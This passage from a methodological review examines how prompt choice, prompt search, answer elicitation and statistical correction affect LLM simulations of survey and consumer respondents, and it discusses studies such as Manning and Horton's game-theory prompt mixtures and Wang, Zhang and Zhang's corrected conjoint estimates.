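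Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose the stricter rule of registering a study for a model that has not been released yet, so that nobody can tune the prompt on it. But a failed replication would be hard to interpret. Since the models in the sneaker test differed even in the direction of the preference, a different result could mean either that the researcher had tuned the prompt on earlier models or that the new model behaves differently.

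*A reporting checklist for large language models* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, aims to make behavioural studies more transparent and reproducible. Publishing the final prompt lets others repeat a study, but the result can be reproducible even if researchers tried 50 prompts and only that one worked.

Declaring a set of prompts stops a researcher from dropping unwelcome results, but not from choosing a convenient set. In the slogan example, a firm that had quietly tried all ten wordings could register only numbers 1, 3, 5, 6 and 9. It could then report every registered result and still show A winning by an average of 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.2. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) argues that even an honest comparison of prompts finds only the best of a limited and arbitrary set that reflects the researcher's intuitions. It would be safer to have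 somebody with no stake in the result write a large pool of wordings, and to draw the registered ones from it at random.

### Who decides that two wordings are equivalent

All these methods need a list of wordings that mean the same thing. Helm and Priebe leave the surveyor to decide which wordings qualify. In their own study, a Mistral model wrote and checked the paraphrases, but some of them change the product. The list includes "sneakers", "running shoes", "comfortable athletic shoes" and "stylish sneakers", and a shopper could sensibly want one and not another. Some of the variation they attribute to phrasing may therefore be a reasonable response to different shoes. The permutation test is still useful in that case, but its result applies to a broader category of footwear than the surveyor may have intended.

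Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, offer some evidence that doubtful paraphrases are not the main problem. They gave personality tests to 13 small open models with five different personas, using five equivalent versions each of the persona text, the task instruction, the test item and the answer symbols. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols moved the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item. Replacing 1 to 5 with A to E plainly doesn't change what a question means, so the largest effects came from the changes least likely to affect meaning. Even in the largest models, with 14 billion parameters, the supposedly neutral changes explained more variation on some items than the persona did.

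That argument doesn't settle the harder cases, such as Brand and colleagues' two versions of the laptop question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) recommends reporting changes in spelling and format separately from rewordings meant to preserve meaning. Readers could then at least discount the results for the rewordings if they think the meaning changed.

To decide which wordings are equivalent, a researcher could randomly assign human respondents to the candidates, as survey methodologists have long done, and see which ones produce the same answers. This requires some of the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace, but only once for a set of wordings that many later studies could use. It would also show when averaging across wordings is the wrong goal. If people answer two wordings differently, a simulation meant to predict a particular survey should use that survey's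 wording, because the average over both would not correspond to any planned survey.

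## Choosing the best prompt: what studies optimise and what they leave open

Averaging over many wordings treats them all as equally good. Most researchers instead choose one prompt, and how far their results can be trusted depends on how they chose it. The table lists four common practices, which a study can combine.

| Practice | What the researchers need to disclose |
|---|---|
| Using one hand-written prompt | Its full text, the exact model and settings, and that they tried no other |
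| Trying several prompts informally | How many they tried, what they changed, and which answers they saw before choosing |
| Searching against human data | The candidates, the measure of success, the human data, and the error on products left out of the search |
| Keeping the prompt and correcting the answers statistically | The human answers used, the correction model, and the estimate from those human answers alone |

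Informal prompt trials are the easiest to leave out of a paper because they feel like preparation. Brand and colleagues left prompt optimisation for future work, but they described some of their informal trials in an appendix.

### How a search works, and how it goes wrong

A systematic search has five steps:

1. Write a set of candidate prompts.
2. Run each one on questions that people have already answered.
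3. Calculate a loss, which is a number for how far the simulated answers are from the human ones.
4. Select the candidate with the lowest loss.
5. Test it once on products or questions that played no part in the search.

The best prompt can depend on which measure of error is used to compare prompts. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans answered two survey questions about vaccines. The six prompts differed in where they mentioned the person's party and in whether their style was casual or formal. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the formal style improved agreement with individual answers about federal oversight of vaccine safety but moved the overall distribution of answers further from the human one. A firm that wants to predict which people will buy a product could therefore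 need a different prompt from one that wants to estimate how many will.

Huang and Lee measure agreement with weighted kappa, which can also rise just because predictions become more spread out. It rose in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, but in eight of those 23 the average squared error rose too.

The search itself creates another problem. Suppose all the candidate prompts are equally good. Each misses the human purchase rate for a product by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and its errors for different products are unrelated. The researcher keeps the prompt that comes closest for one product and uses it for the next.

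| Prompts tried | Winner's average miss on the product in the search | Its average miss on the next product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 8.0 points |
| 50 | 0.2 points | 8.0 points |

The best of 50 candidate prompts looks almost perfect but is no better than one picked at random. Holding out half of the respondents would not reveal this, because both halves judged the same product and have nearly the same purchase rate. Searching over several products at once would help, because a prompt is less likely to fit all of them by chance.

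### Prompts based on a theory

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) proposes a way to guard against this. It starts with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. If people with $20 offer between $6 and $9, a prompt that tells the model to pick a random number between 6 and 9 will fit these offers, no matter how the players are split into training and test groups. That prompt is useless when the sum is $5, whereas "You are self-interested but fair" might work in both games.

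They therefore take their candidate prompts from a theory of the behaviour, search on one game and test on games with different rules. Their main example is a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they asked for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In the original experiment, people most often chose 17 or 18. GPT-4o, without further instructions, chose 19 in 87% of runs.

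Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which described how many steps ahead a player thinks. Instead of selecting one, they looked for the mixture that best matched the human choices:

minimise d(P, Σ w_θ · P_θ), with all w_θ ≥ 0 and Σ w_θ = 1

Here *P* is the human distribution of choices, P_θ is the distribution under prompt θ, w_θ is that prompt's weight and *d* is the loss. Two prompts together received 81% of the weight. One described a player who thinks one to three steps ahead, and the other described a player who varies between zero and five steps.

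The next table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human choices. The divergence is zero for a perfect match and grows when the simulation assigns little probability to numbers that people often choose.

| Game | Use | GPT-4o without instructions | Weighted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Search | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Lower requests cost almost nothing | Test | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| A request of 20 also beats 11 | Test | 0.95 | 0.28 |

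For comparison, they ran the same search on prompts with no connection to the theory. Prompts based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types hardly improved the fit, even in the original game. Among the historical figures, Julius Caesar got 89% of the weight in that game. Ten prompts of the form "You always pick N" fit the original game perfectly but did worse than the uninstructed model in both test games.

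After fixing the weights, Manning and Horton recruited 1,000 people for four new games, which were played by the 955 who passed a validation check. The weighted prompts reduced the divergence by 53% to 73%. Manning and Horton then defined a family of 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and had about three people play each. On average, the weighted prompts assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as the uninstructed model did, 1.48 times as much as a standard behavioural model of strategic thinking and 1.38 times as much as a game-theoretic equilibrium.

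The ratio against a uniform guess, which gives every permitted number the same probability, was only 1.22. The uniform guess therefore did better than the uninstructed model and both theoretical benchmarks, so much of the weighted prompts' lead came from comparing them with weak alternatives.

The evidence for testing on new games is stronger than the evidence for starting from a theory. A Julius Caesar prompt is a weak comparison because he is not a serious model of strategic play. A large set of sensible prompts written without the theory would have been fairer. The original game was also designed to reveal how many steps ahead people think, so Manning and Horton knew which theory to use. The right theory is less obvious for other choices, such as which toothpaste to buy. Manning and Horton both have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the study's simulated players.

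### Turning free text into a rating

Changing the form of the answer can help more than rewording the instructions. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy new personal care products. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a number directly, they nearly always answered 3, while people mostly answered 4 or 5.

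The researchers instead had the model write a short statement about buying the product. A second model turned the statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared this embedding with those of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and gave each rating a probability in proportion to the similarity. They averaged the results over six sets of reference statements. In a third version, the simulated respondent wrote the statement and another copy of the model rated it.

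Maier and colleagues used two measures of fit. Distribution similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative human and simulated shares, so 0.88 means a gap of at most 12 percentage points at any point on the scale. Correlation attainment measures whether the simulation ranks products as people do:

attainment = correlation of simulated with human product averages / correlation between two halves of the human sample

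The denominator allows for noise in the human surveys. If the two halves correlate at only 0.70, a simulation that correlates with people at 0.63 scores 90% (0.63/0.70).

| Method | Attainment, GPT-4o | Attainment, Gemini | Similarity, GPT-4o | Similarity, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct number | About 80% | About 80% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Text, rated by the model | 85% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Text, rated by similarity | 90% | About 90% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

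The gain in distribution similarity is large but less impressive than it looks. Part of the spread comes from the conversion, because a single sentence resembles all five reference statements to some degree, so even identical answers from every simulated customer would produce a range of ratings. The average human ratings also hardly varied between products (mean 4.0, standard deviation 0.1), so one fixed distribution could match most of the surveys well.

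In a further test, the researchers removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompt. Distribution similarity rose to 0.91, but attainment fell from 92% to 50%. A search that minimised only the distribution error would have selected this prompt, even though it was much worse at distinguishing good products from bad ones.

The reference statements are effectively part of the prompt, so researchers should disclose how they chose them. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports exact matches in 88–90% of cases with statements about satisfaction and purchase intent, but in only 33–56% with statements about ease and importance. A sunscreen test in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) used six locked sets of statements, so researchers could not adjust them to fit the results.

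Maier and colleagues say only that their surveys came from a leading personal care corporation. Two of the nine authors work at Colgate-Palmolive and the other seven at PyMC Labs, a consultancy. Both companies could profit if simulating customers works.

### Asking for the whole distribution

A researcher who needs only the share of people choosing each option can ask the model for those shares in one prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, explain why this may work better than pooling many single answers. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A all 200 times. When they asked for the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

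That test is easy, because the prompt already contains the numbers. The more useful evidence comes from 100 American opinion questions. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the gap from the human results was 0.46 when the answers of 100 personas were pooled and 0.22 when the model was asked once for the whole distribution. The personas varied too little. Of the persona-question pairs tested repeatedly, 57% gave the same answer all 50 times. Shuffling the options and rephrasing the question for each persona reduced the gap by 21%.

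GPT-4o's training data may include the published results of these surveys, whereas a new product has no published results. Asking the model for percentages seems more likely to make it reproduce those results than asking it to answer as a particular person.

Asking a model repeatedly for single choices does not measure the same thing as asking it to state a distribution. When Huang and Diggans asked a Llama model for travel destinations, the two methods gave very different results at both low and high temperatures. Sun and Zhang's diaper study had a similar result. For a pricing study, it would be worth testing both methods on a few products with known sales.

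### Correcting the answers

A researcher can also keep the same prompt, measure the error in the model's answers and correct for it. Suppose a model buys a product in 60% of 10,000 simulated questions. In the 200 questions for which the researcher also has human answers, the model buys in 58% and people buy in 45%. Subtracting the 13-point difference from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 47%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many predictions with a small human sample.

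In *Large Language Models for Market Research*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang apply a similar idea to conjoint analysis. They first take a small set of questions answered by both people and the model, and estimate g_j(x, z), the probability that a person picks option *j* when the attributes are *x* and the model picked *z*. They then apply this to a large set of questions that only the model has answered and find the logit coefficients β that maximise

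(1/n) · Σ_i Σ_j g_j(x_i, z_i) · log P_j(x_i; β)

where P_j is the logit probability of option *j* and *n* is the number of simulated answers. If people choose option A in 60% of the cases where the model does, a simulated choice of A counts as 0.6 of a choice for A and 0.4 for the alternatives.

The data came from a 2020 survey in which 1,971 American adults compared hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in seven attributes, such as efficacy, side effects and country of origin. Wang, Zhang and Zhang excluded respondents who selected neither vaccine, because many public chatbots would not make that choice, so the study covers only which vaccine people prefer, not whether they want one. The next table shows how adding 1,000 answers from GPT-4o to 100 human answers changed the average percentage error of the coefficients.

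| Prompt or training | Simulated answers only | Human and simulated answers pooled | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | +22.5 points | +17.3 points | −8.1 points |
| Compares the attributes one by one first | +27.4 points | +20.5 points | −8.1 points |
| Ten human answers as examples | +19.2 points | +14.6 points | −8.3 points |
| Fine-tuned on 50 human answers | +11.6 points | +8.0 points | −9.6 points |

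Pooling made the estimates worse because the simulated answers outnumbered the human ones ten to one and pulled the coefficients towards the model's preferences. A correction reduced the variation in error between the rows from almost 16 points to 1.5, so the choice of prompt mattered much less. Wang, Zhang and Zhang call the search for a model and prompt that happen to match people a "wild goose chase".

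They report that the method saves 79.8% of the human data with 50 human answers and 24.9% with 200, which is only 40 people answering five questions each. Those figures come from the fine-tuned model, which did best. If the 50 answers used for fine-tuning were additional to the 200, counting them would reduce the lower figure to about 6%. The saving shrinks as the human sample grows, and it might be negligible at the size of Brand and colleagues' main studies, which each collected about 3,600 human answers.

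A second test, with 200 people's choices of sports cars, gave savings of 5.1% to 60.3%. Seven of the ten combinations of model and prompt produced no statistically detectable savings with 200 human answers. The journal version of *Large Language Models for Market Research* lists OpenAI as a funder.

A correction applies to the prompt, model and population it was estimated for, so researchers who change any of these need to collect new human answers or at least check that the correction still holds. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) also finds that a small human sample can reduce biases caused by the choice of prompt or model. Researchers can use correction and still search for a better prompt, and *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites evidence that prompting, fine-tuning and correction complement one another.

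### Weighting simulated customers

Manning and Horton's mixture gave every prompt a weight, and personas can be weighted the same way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Amazon, weighted personas in *Agentic Economic Modeling* to study a real experiment on delivery options in an online shop. In that experiment, new features for the faster options reduced the share of same-day deliveries. The experiment covered 906 postal regions, and the researchers had only each region's totals, not individual choices.

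Researchers created more than 17,000 personas and had a model choose delivery options for them. They used the human results from 10% of the regions to learn a weight for each combination of persona and order, then estimated the effect in the other regions.

| Source | Change in the same-day share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People in the 10% of regions used for training | −0.57 ± 0.27 |
| Weighted personas, other regions | −0.65 ± 0.10 |
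| Alternative correction model, other regions | −0.39 ± 0.09 |
| People in the other regions | −0.60 ± 0.09 |

The weighted personas came close to the human result, with a much narrower margin than the training regions alone gave. But the alternative model had an equally narrow margin and was wrong. The margins account for the limited human data but not for the possibility that the correction model has the wrong form. A company that had run the experiment in only 10% of the regions would have estimated −0.57 ± 0.27, which is compatible with both models, so it would have had no clear way to choose between them. Weighting thus moves some of the uncertainty from the prompt to the correction model.

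Zhang and colleagues also applied Wang, Zhang and Zhang's method to a large conjoint study of delivery options. For one test product, the correction reduced the error by 16.6 points compared with the 10% human sample alone. Simple pooling reduced the error by 8.4 points, although it had increased the error for vaccines with GPT-4o.

### Design tests in which better settings hardly helped

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, May 2026) is less encouraging about improving simulations without human answers. It used 29 tests in which organisations had asked a total of 2,073 people which of several designs, such as app screens or illustrations, they preferred. The tests contained 78 choices. In the baseline, GPT-4.1 received the images and a description of the whole audience and produced simulated people's answers in batches of 20 people. The researchers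 then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Choices with a significant difference from people |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, a reasoning model | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.2 instead of 1 | 41% |
| Sampling limited to the likeliest tokens | 38% |
| No details about the audience | 46% |
| One persona per conversation | 91% |

The simulated and human favourites matched in 53% of the choices at baseline and 65% with GPT-5.2. Because the changes were not statistically significant, the researchers conclude that model, sampling and persona details have little effect. With only 78 choices, though, a real gain of 12 points could easily miss significance. Their tests also treated the two sets of results as independent, although both models faced the same choices. A paired comparison would have been more sensitive.

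The last row shows a large effect of prompt design. Simulating people one by one, as most studies do, produced answers with far too little variety, while asking for a group's answers together came much closer to the right amount. Jang and colleagues found the same with opinion questions.

The result for audience details may be compatible with Maier and colleagues' finding that demographics were essential. In their study, demographics helped to rank products but did not improve the fit of the distribution, which is mainly what Kuric and colleagues measured. The tasks also differ, since income is more likely to affect whether people buy a product than which button they like.

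All three authors are affiliated with UXtweak, the platform that supplied the data and sells tests with real people, so they have the opposite commercial interest from Maier and colleagues. They disclose that they refined their prompts on 14 studies to get more consistent answers. They left out example answers and fine-tuning because they thought any improvement might not generalise to other people or tasks. A researcher could check this with their data by searching for prompts or estimating a correction on 15 of the 29 tests, then measuring the error on the other 14.
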